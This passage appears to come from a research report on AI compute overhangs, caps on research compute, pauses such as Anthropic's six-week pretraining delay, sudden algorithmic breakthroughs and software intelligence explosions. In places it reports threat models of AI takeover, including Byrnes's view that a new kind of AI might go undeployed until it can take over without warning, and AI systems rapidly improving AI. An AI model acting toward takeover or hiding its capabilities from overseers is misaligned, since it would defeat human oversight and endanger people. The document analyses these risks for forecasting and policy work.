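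The first of these reasons shortens the plan by a fixed amount. Suppose a dangerous model takes a third of the compute the designers assumed. Secret projects would reach it one year sooner if methods improve threefold a year, or about 20 months sooner if they improve 1.9-fold a year. The second reason could matter more. A project with a hundredth of the necessary compute would need 4.2 years to make up the difference if methods improve threefold a year, but only 2.6 years if they improve sixfold a year.

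Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start pre-training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If dangerous capabilities first appear in models of that size, secret projects are much further from reaching them.

Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his point about the threshold for danger seems right. The disclosure is only weak evidence that good methods are easy to find, since Anthropic found its own with one of the largest compute budgets in the world. But under Plan A, the companies would publish their methods, so a secret project wouldn't have to find them. The disclosure therefore shortens the time Plan A could probably last, though nobody can say by how much without knowing which capabilities are dangerous and how much compute they take.

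### A cap on the share of compute used for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that AI companies should limit the share of their compute used to make AI more capable. Their category of "capabilities" compute covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with any of this inside the company. It also covers work for customers if the company later trains on the results.

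First, each company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Anthropic has proposed publishing a similar breakdown. Companies would then move compute from capabilities work to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway progress in which AI systems build better AI systems, by about a year.

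The proposal assumes that developers shift the curve by using a lot of research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would make progress 1.9 times slower if labour stayed the same. Labour would probably fall too, because the cap includes AI researchers. If AI did all the work and its output fell in proportion to compute, progress would be 4.3 times slower.

The effect would fade as companies bought more chips. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of it will be as much as 64% was at the start after a little over a year, which fits Larsen and Dean's estimate of the delay. To slow progress for longer, companies would have to keep lowering the share or cap the absolute amount.

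If good methods need few chips, the cap would slow invention much less. A company with 100,000 H100s could still use 15,000 for capabilities work, nearly 2,000 times the eight that would have sufficed for half of the inventions in Barnett's 2025 study. The cap would not rule out any of those inventions. It would reduce the number and size of the tests a company could run, though the company could recover part of the loss by choosing its experiments more carefully. Companies would also be tempted to label capabilities research as safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition to separate the two, and they count work that serves both purposes as capabilities work.

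This cap depends less than MIRI's on whether gains grow with scale. A company could still make one very large run, but it would have less compute left to look for something worth running. If most gains do grow with scale, the company could use a single large run to find and use a method that researchers under a cap of 10^24 operations would struggle to confirm.

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place. Audited disclosures would help with either one, and would also give outsiders the research compute figures they need to settle the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration.

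## What a compute overhang is

In general, a "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang" is existing hardware that would support much more capable AI as soon as researchers find a missing method or a government lifts a restriction. Opponents of pauses and caps on AI development often warn that chips and ideas would accumulate while a limit lasted, creating an overhang, and that AI would improve abruptly once the limit ended. But people apply the term to at least five situations, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

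### Five situations with the same name

| Situation | What holds AI back | What releases the overhang | Can anyone measure it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing method | Nobody knows how to use the hardware well | An invention | No |
| Unfunded scale-up | Nobody has paid to run a known method at full scale | Money | Roughly, from budgets and chip counts |
| Cheap copies | Nobody has trained the model yet | The end of a training run | Roughly, from the size of the model |
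| Wasteful first version | The first human-level AI uses inefficient methods | Later research, perhaps by the AI itself | No |
| Pause backlog | A law, treaty or promise | The end of the restriction | The chips, but not the methods |

The Transformer is an example of a missing method, since the hardware of 2012 could already have trained a small one. An unfunded scale-up uses methods that already exist. In 2020, for example, several technology companies could have afforded a much larger version of OpenAI's GPT-3 training run.

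Many copies of a model can run at once after training because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. By the usual rule, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, while producing a token takes about two per parameter. The compute used to train a model could therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, that is 30 trillion tokens. If training took 90 days, the same chips could then produce 3.9 million tokens a second, enough for nearly 400,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. Even so, one training run could take the world from having no access to a capability to having a great many copies of it, as a comment on the blog of AI Impacts,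 a research group that studies the future of AI, points out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked how quickly AI would advance after it reached human level. If software were the last thing needed to reach that level, there might already be enough hardware to run vast numbers of fast copies of the AI, and the advance could be very quick.

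Later writers also used the term for progress before human-level AI, and its meaning became less clear. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* asks people to stop using the phrase or define it each time. Its author asked some friends what it meant and got several answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers this definition useless unless it specifies the methods, because good enough methods would need very little hardware. The author's own candidate definition is the unfunded scale-up, in which developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger.

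One commenter replied that this definition leaves out the strategically important possibility that developers are one or a few easy insights away from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) with much less compute than today's largest runs use. AGI here means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The commenter suggested separating a "pre-AGI" overhang, which covers that case, from a "post-AGI" overhang, which is the gap between the intelligence of the first AGI and that of a better design trained with the same compute.

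AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) uses "overhang" to mean the backlog that builds up during a pause, which is the difference between what AI can do under the pause and what it could do if the pause had never happened or had completely ended.

### Available compute divided by necessary compute

A natural measure of an overhang is

R = C_available / C_best

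R is C_available divided by C_best, where C_available is the compute a developer could devote to a task and C_best is the compute the best possible method would need for it. If R is 1, the developer has just enough compute. If R is 1,000, the developer could do the task a thousand times over, or do something much harder. Anyone who quotes a value of R has to specify which result they mean and whether they are counting the compute to train a system or to run it.

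C_best is hard to determine because, for most tasks, nobody has proved how little compute is enough, and the best possible method has usually not been invented. Researchers can calculate a minimum value for a past overhang by using the best method they know now. For example, a team with AlexNet's two graphics cards and 90 days in 2012 had at least seven times the compute it needed to beat the translation systems of early 2017. Nobody could have calculated that figure in 2012, because it depends on an architecture from 2017. The true value was probably higher, since researchers have found better methods since 2017.

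For an unfunded scale-up, we can replace C_best with the compute used in the largest run so far. The resulting ratio is easier to estimate beforehand, but it measures only how far developers could move along a known curve.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess is one of the easiest fields in which to compare old and new programs, because the old ones still run and Elo ratings put players of different eras on roughly the same scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chips made specially for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum writer hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level if it ran a modern program, Stockfish 8.

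To imitate slower machines, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, and ran it in about 10,000 matches against slowed versions of itself and older programs. hippke then used old benchmarks to link each speed to processors of a particular year. At 68 million instructions a second, Stockfish's rating fell to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 could perform 70 million, so with the right program an ordinary desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. The post puts the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

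The test favored the old machines because hippke kept the memory at a modern level. On still slower computers, the gap between old and new programs shrank. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. The experiment also measures only the compute needed to play. Stockfish's developers tested their changes in huge numbers of games on volunteers' computers, which a programmer with one 486 could not have done. As with the Transformer, the method might have been impossible to develop on old hardware, even though the finished version would have run on it.

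In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed running the test in both directions. He suggested measuring how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one on old hardware, and how much an old program needs to beat a new one on new hardware. The two ratios can differ a lot because programmers write for the hardware available at the time.

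hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, took up the second half. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, had a rating of 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium. On a modern machine it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. From this hippke calculated that some 200 times more compute had raised Rebel's rating by only 274 points. The full gap between Rebel on the old computer and Stockfish on the new one was 1,215 points, so faster hardware accounts for 23% of it and better programming for 77%.

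Over a shorter period, between the Stockfish versions of 2013 and 2021, hardware accounted for about half the progress. Extra compute brings chess programs diminishing returns, so the share of progress that an old program gains from a new machine shrinks as the period gets longer. hippke concluded that no fixed percentage is right for hardware's share.

Stockfish 13 roughly matched Rebel when it examined 20,000 positions a move to Rebel's 16 million, an 800-fold difference. This comparison is more relevant to an overhang than the percentages, because it measures what a better method could have done with limited hardware, while the percentages describe how far the old method would have got with more hardware.

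### The production-planning benchmark

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology cited an even bigger gain in linear programming, a way of finding the best plan, such as how much a factory should make, within a set of limits. According to the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. *Algorithms Rule Performance*, by brianpeiris, quotes the passage.

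On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the gain and hardware for 39%. A 2003 computer running the 1988 algorithms would have needed about a month, while a 1988 computer running the 2003 algorithms would have needed about 17 hours. The overhang is that a company in 1988 had, in principle, enough processing speed to solve the problem overnight.

In practice its computer might not have had enough memory. The benchmark apparently comes from tests described in slides by the software company Gurobi (2015). The testers ran old versions of the program CPLEX on a single 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and the planning model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The benchmark also covers only one problem, and a striking example is more likely to reach a president's advisers than an ordinary one.

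*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, a broader comparison, found a less lopsided result, with better algorithms mattering at least as much as better hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. SAT solvers determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

Large overhangs therefore seem fairly common in hindsight. In chess and planning, however, programmers took 15 to 25 years to use them up, while computers were also getting faster. We can't infer from a large R how quickly anyone will find the missing method.

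### How a pause could build a backlog

A pause backlog differs from these cases because everyone knows what is holding AI back. AI Impacts describes a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that is then lifted completely. Chips improve during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train much larger models than before. AI then advances very quickly until it is back on its old trend, which gives safety researchers less time to study each new generation of models and society less time to adapt. If a pause would lead to this, steady progress might be safer.

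The size of the backlog depends mostly on what the pause allows to continue. Suppose chip budgets stay flat, compute per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, and methods improve 1.9-fold a year, which is Forethought's estimate for research at a fixed scale. After five years, developers could use about 90 times as much effective compute as at the start. If training compute could still grow fourfold a year and methods kept improving threefold a year, they could use about 250,000 times as much. If the pause also stopped research and chip production, there would be almost no backlog.

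The assumption that chips accumulate is weakest for a complete ban on AI. AI Impacts points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, so a ban would remove much of the reason to improve and make them. This argument has become stronger since 2023, because AI companies' demand now drives much of the expansion in chip production. It is weaker for a cap on training that lets companies keep selling access to their existing models, because they would still buy chips to serve customers and could switch them to training when the cap ended.

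Methods would probably keep improving during a pause unless it also covered research. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, expects developers under a cap to build specialised chips, realistic test environments and systems that combine many small models, all of which they could use at once when the cap ended. But inventors would struggle to confirm methods whose benefits appear only in large runs. AI Impacts also expects a ban to drive away investors and, more slowly, researchers, who would take longer to return.

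The idea that developers would then rush to catch up assumes that the restriction ends all at once. AI Impacts considers this unusual, since governments find it easier to pass regulations than to repeal them, and tend to extend temporary ones. For example, in 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year. Scientists have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still stricter than they were before the halt.

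The same LessWrong reader thinks countries would most likely abandon an international pause because of a war, and would then develop AI as fast as they could. Governments that ended a pause by choice could raise the compute limit in steps so that developers used up the backlog gradually, but they probably wouldn't do this in a crisis.

A pause can still be useful even if AI later catches up completely with its old trend. Suppose AI normally advances one step a year, and that after a five-year pause it advances three steps a year. It then takes two and a half years to return to the old trend, and until then every step arrives later than it would have without the pause. However, people get only four months to adjust to each step instead of a year. The pause is worse overall only if that lost time with each new generation of models matters more than the extra years beforehand. It could matter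 more if researchers need the dangerous models themselves to learn how to control them, but not if they can do most of their safety work on existing models.

### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for historical examples of a pause backlog in its own 21 case studies of technological progress and in a database with 135 entries. It examined several hundred graphs, looking for steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because an important input had improved during the pause.

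The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on the record, so someone might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

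Optical fibres followed the expected curve more closely, but for a different reason. Each earlier generation of cable had usually needed one big change in design, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also had slow periods that ended when physicists found new designs. No outside restriction caused these pauses, so they are closer to a missing method than to a pause backlog.

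Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, is one of the few clear cases of a government reversing a ban. The author found no good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Nuclear power is one example of what people expect from lifting a restriction. American reactors got cheaper in the 1960s, then much more expensive as safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power say lighter regulation could cut costs tenfold, back to 1960s levels. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the earlier downward trend to today and predict a millionfold fall. This is weak evidence, because the trend covers only 1963 to 1966 and AI Impacts itself doubts that it would have lasted.

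The search gives some reason to doubt that technologies normally catch up after a pause. But only a few of the hundreds of graphs are relevant, since governments rarely stop a technology and then let it resume. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog argues that AI could be different, because most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. If AI is limited mainly by compute, its most important input could keep getting cheaper during a pause.

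Readers on LessWrong proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample, since it restricted warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small one, and by one reader's count its carrier strength had grown more than eightfold by 1945. AI Impacts investigated and found a possible overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian, but not for the other great powers. However, the tonnage figures were too unreliable to settle the question, and in places seemed wrong by a factor of ten. The more basic problem is that the United States was at war and would have built many carriers anyway. The episode fits the worry about pauses that end in a crisis, but we can't tell from it how much of the growth was a backlog from the treaty.

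### Anthropic's training delay

A small pause is now under way at Anthropic. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

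The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Because research and development continue during the delay, about 95% of the six weeks does not postpone those capabilities on this estimate.

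Better methods explain some of this. If methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 12% less compute to reach the same result, and at sixfold about 19% less. A run planned for 100 days would then take 12 to 19 fewer days, which makes up less than half of the 42-day delay. The rest has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic can use the waiting chips for experiments or post-training, its current models can keep helping with research, and other companies have not stopped. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just pretrained some models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Others replied that the company was taking several costly steps at once, and that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

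The estimate supports part of the argument about backlogs, because it describes a pause in which chips stay available, methods improve and the developer catches up. But it comes from a model, so it depends on the forecasters' assumptions and can't confirm them. It also covers only one company briefly delaying one activity. A five-year worldwide ban on research would leave developers with much less progress to catch up on.

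The same model gives very different results for a limit on research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it down. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger AI model to improve the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in the model and a 14-day wait by 37. They consider these delays modest and explain that research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait, probably because the wait applies to every new AI model and slows the research that leads to the next one.

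Lifland still supports pauses despite the small effect of Anthropic's delay. His group wants companies to pause AI research itself as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Pausing research would stop much of the improvement in methods that lets a late training run catch up, but chips would still accumulate unless governments also limited chip production.

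## Whether one insight could release an overhang suddenly

An overhang caused by a pause comes with some warning, because everyone can see the restriction and argue about when to lift it. But if existing chips could support far more capable AI with an algorithm that nobody has thought of, someone could think of it at any time, without such warning.

An insight of this kind would transform AI abruptly only if four premises hold:

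1. Existing hardware far exceeds what the best possible method needs.
2. A single insight that someone could realistically find captures much of that difference.
3. The gain comes at once, without years of refinement or larger computers.
4. Whoever finds the insight can use it before anyone else reacts.

Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 6% chance. In hindsight, old computers could have done far more in chess and production planning than they did, which supports the first premise. But programmers took 15 to 25 years to use up those overhangs, which counts against the third.

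### The brain as evidence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that we should expect "foom", slang for AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. He expects that large language models will never be able to found a company and build it into a large business without human help. He thinks that they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that someone will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that has it.

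His evidence is the human brain. Its cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and he believes it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random. The design has to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, so a fairly compact algorithm can produce such inventions. Neuroscientists still don't know how it works.

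Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. Hoffmann's team used about 6 × 10^23 operations to train its largest model that year, and a thousandth of that is 6 × 10^20. A cluster that completes a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days performs 6 × 10^20 operations in 47 seconds, so in principle it could train more than 1,800 such systems a day.

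Byrnes also expects very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, between the first impressive results and superintelligence. The *AI 2027* scenario has millions of person-years over the same stretch. He argues that an algorithm that can learn any job doesn't need separate engineering for each one, just as a person gets better at operating a new remote-controlled robot within hours by practising.

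The brain is good evidence for the first premise, but the size of the overhang is very uncertain. By a common rough estimate, the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years. That is a hundredth of a 10^26-operation training run, so there would still be an overhang. But a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second would need 300 years to do the same training. Byrnes's figure is about 1,700 times lower because he thinks the brain's useful computations are much simpler.

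The brain is much weaker evidence for the second premise. It shows that a good algorithm exists, but evolution found it through an enormous search over hundreds of millions of years. People may find it much faster, or may need many separate insights.

### Why someone might not have found it already

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that someone would already have found a far better method if one existed, given how much money it would make. Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

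He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a $1 million prize that was still unsolved when he wrote. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026, which fits his point that a search can fail for years and still succeed, and suggests that AI may shorten such searches. But these examples show only that late breakthroughs are possible, and most come from fields where nobody was spending billions of dollars on the search.

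A better objection is that a weaker version of the new method would probably come first. Suppose the first version needs a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, or about 10^27 operations on the rough estimate above. Only the largest companies could train it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, researchers would take more than six years to bring the requirement down to 10^24. At tenfold a year they would take three years, and even at 60-fold about 20 months. In the meantime, a company that had trained the early version could combine it with language models and sell the result, so the world would know about the method before the requirement fell that far.

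Self-taught Go followed this pattern. DeepMind's first version used thousands of chips, and KataGo later cut the computation needed fiftyfold. Evolution also suggests that progress would be gradual. It works through small changes that are mostly useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably doesn't need every part in place to be useful. But engineers copying the brain might add the parts in a different order, and they could have nearly all of them in place and still have a system that does nothing impressive until they add the last one.

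Byrnes is right about the speed only if incomplete versions would do almost nothing that language models can't already do. That is possible, but he gives no example of a general-purpose AI method that developed this way. Most past methods had weaker versions that people could use or at least measure, which makes the third premise less likely than the first.

### A method found late

Large AI companies constantly run experiments at many scales, so if a method's gain grows with compute, they should notice it while the gain is still small. The rest of the gain should then arrive gradually as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold in 2017 to several hundredfold by 2023.

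A 77-fold gain is still large. It equals about three years of growth in training compute at the usual fourfold a year. Part of the gain may come from poorly tuned LSTMs, but if the estimate is roughly right, the most important invention in language modelling brought a large jump at the start.

Forethought explains how a jump could be larger still. A method that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if nobody found it until training runs were much bigger. If the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, as in the example used throughout this report, going from 3 to 100 takes 1.2 million times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, researchers would have to miss the method for ten years, or for nine if the gain rises with compute at the steeper rate that Gundlach's team fitted for the Transformer.

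Developers would have to overlook the method for all that time, even as it became easier to notice. That seems unlikely for a modest change to current models. It is more plausible for a design that nobody tests at scale because it does badly in small experiments and needs different software or chips.

Forethought also argues that each new scale may make it possible to use methods that did not work at smaller scales. By analogy, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. Similarly, organising 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organising ten.

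New pools don't necessarily cause sudden jumps, because a method's gain is usually close to 1 when training runs first become large enough for it to help, and then grows. There are two likely exceptions. Developers might increase compute so quickly that they skip the stage when the gain is small, for example after a government lifts a cap. Or a method might do almost nothing until models reach a certain ability and then help a great deal, as may be the case with reinforcement learning.

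OpenAI's reasoning models are the closest recent example. On the version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that Kaplan used, o1 was roughly a year's usual progress ahead of GPT-4o, even though the two had the same pre-training loss. Some of that gain came from using more compute for each answer.

### Faster matrix multiplication

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). A much faster way to multiply them could make every existing AI chip more useful without changing the models. In autumn 2026, AI found a method that is much faster in theory.

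The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to blocks of larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics brought the matrix multiplication exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and OpenAI reports that it has formalised this result in the proof checker Lean.

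The large language model GPT-3 has matrices 12,288 numbers wide. If multiplying them really took n^2.25 operations instead of n³, it would take about 1,170 times fewer operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would then need less than 10^23, and every developer could benefit as soon as engineers rewrote the software. The first two premises would hold, and the third would nearly hold.

But an exponent describes only how the number of operations grows with n. The new method takes k·n^2.25 operations, where k is a constant, so it beats the ordinary one only if n is greater than k^(4/3). If k is a million, the new method is faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows.

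*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the original proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". The proof shows that fast methods exist but doesn't construct one. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the result to every number system in which division works. Their proof combines many copies of a small problem into one huge problem, and the overhead becomes negligible only as the number of copies grows without limit.

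Pass (2026) constructed an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Its basic step saves a few polynomial multiplications. For example, it can recover ten products and part of an eleventh from nine multiplications, but some of the polynomials must be a third longer, so a single step saves very little. Pass combines many steps until the savings outweigh the extra length, and each added step increases the minimum size of matrix on which the algorithm is usable.

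Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. The proof's formulas suggest that the construction becomes faster than ordinary multiplication only for matrices with more than 10^60 rows. A construction designed for small matrices could become faster at a far smaller size, but matrices in AI models usually have only thousands or tens of thousands of rows. The new method is therefore not faster at any practical size, and Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

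Even Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which works at ordinary sizes, has had little effect on AI. One round saves an eighth of the multiplications but requires more additions and data movement and increases rounding error. AI developers still mostly use the ordinary method, more than 50 years after Strassen's was invented.

OpenAI's lower bound also limits how large this overhang can be. According to its paper, an exact method for matrices of size n > 1 needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, although the Lean version covers only the exponent, not this exact figure. If the figure is right, any exact method at GPT-3's width needs at least about 1/2,300 of the ordinary number of multiplications. Researchers rarely have such a minimum for a task's compute. The bound doesn't cover approximate arithmetic or models that need fewer matrix multiplications, so developers can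 still save more by using either.

In this case, a sudden insight closed the whole theoretical gap, according to OpenAI's lower bound, but brought no immediate practical gain. Refinement might still be quick. Pass, who used OpenAI's coding tool extensively, published an explicit algorithm four weeks after the original proof. But a practical method might need another insight, and nobody knows whether one exists.

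### How long the discoverer would have

The fourth premise depends on how quickly others can copy the insight and how long the discoverer needs to exploit it. Outsiders re-proved the matrix result within three to four weeks, but OpenAI had published its proof. OpenAI kept its training method for reasoning models secret, and DeepSeek still reproduced that method's results in about four months.

If the method needed a large training run, a company could train a new model in four months but probably couldn't do much more. It would also need to move chips from other work, which its staff, suppliers or customers might notice. A developer that could train a powerful system on one graphics card would have none of these problems.

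Even so, the upper end of Byrnes's range, thirty person-years, would leave some time, though the lower end would leave none. Thirty person-years is three years of work for a team of ten, or under four months for a team of a hundred if they could divide the work perfectly. Byrnes also expects that nobody will deploy the new kind of AI, even inside a company, before it is powerful enough to take over, so the public might get no warning.

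### Many small insights found by AI

An overhang could also disappear quickly through many small insights, if AI systems found them fast enough. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI improves AI algorithms, which gives the developer more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms faster still.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a parameter called r, which Davidson estimates as

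r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

If each doubling of research input doubles efficiency, r is 1. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research it does. In a simple version of the model, each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, so if the first takes three months, efficiency would grow without limit within about 15 months. In practice some physical limit would stop it. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows.

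Scale-dependent methods can make r look too high. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a company discovers mixture of experts when its largest runs use 10^22 operations, and measures the gain after those runs have grown to 10^25. Much of the large gain it measures comes from the thousandfold increase in compute. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would be roughly fixed, so the gain would be smaller.

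He corrects for this by comparing the methods at the old amount of compute. In his example with models from 2025 and 2026, this reduces the yearly gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which cuts the growth rate by 24% on a logarithmic scale. An estimated r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, below the level needed for an explosion, while any estimate above 1.31 would stay above that level.

Davidson still expects the real effect to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months. Once a method is part of the baseline, its growing advantage no longer counts as new progress. If a gain grows as the fourth root of compute, and compute grows fourfold a year, waiting a year to measure the gain inflates it by 41%, while waiting three months inflates it by 9%.

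This reasoning doesn't fix estimates based on the published history of language models. Forethought's earlier correction for fixed compute lengthened the doubling time from about 7 months to 13, which would cut r nearly in half. Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about how companies keep their records, and he asks them to publish the data.

Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely later. Forethought points out that if the largest training runs reach 10^32 operations, AI researchers might find many methods that do not work at 10^27. The past would then be a poor guide to how much progress is possible at fixed compute.

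### Whether fixed research compute stops the process

AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, extra researchers may just wait their turn to use them. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another piece by Davidson, examines this objection using a standard economic formula:

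Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is research compute, L is the research labour of people and AI, and α is the weight on compute, which he sets at 0.5. The parameter ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is below zero and K stays at its present level, progress cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace, however much labour is added. The table gives the pace for increasing amounts of labour.

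| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI argued that the process would stop early, using a value of −0.4 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Greenblatt's formula for research at Anthropic is the last row with slightly different weights on labour and compute.

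Forethought gives several reasons to think that compute would limit AI research less than economic studies suggest. Those studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to machinery, not thousandfold ones. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster too. In a small survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

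Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that their number would stay fixed. Forethought answers that progress didn't slow over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments fell because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

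That answer is less convincing if many gains depend on scale. Companies could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but each was much larger than its predecessors. The larger scale made new kinds of methods possible and good methods easier to notice. If the number of chips were fixed, experiments would stop growing. However, if a method such as reinforcement learning depends on how capable the model is, better algorithms could make the method work without a larger run.

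Some improvements need few experiments. Nine of the 36 methods in Barnett's study took a negligible number of operations to develop, and the matrix result came from mathematics. AI researchers would concentrate on this kind of work if chips were scarce. But the matrix result also shows that a theoretical advance may not speed up any real model.

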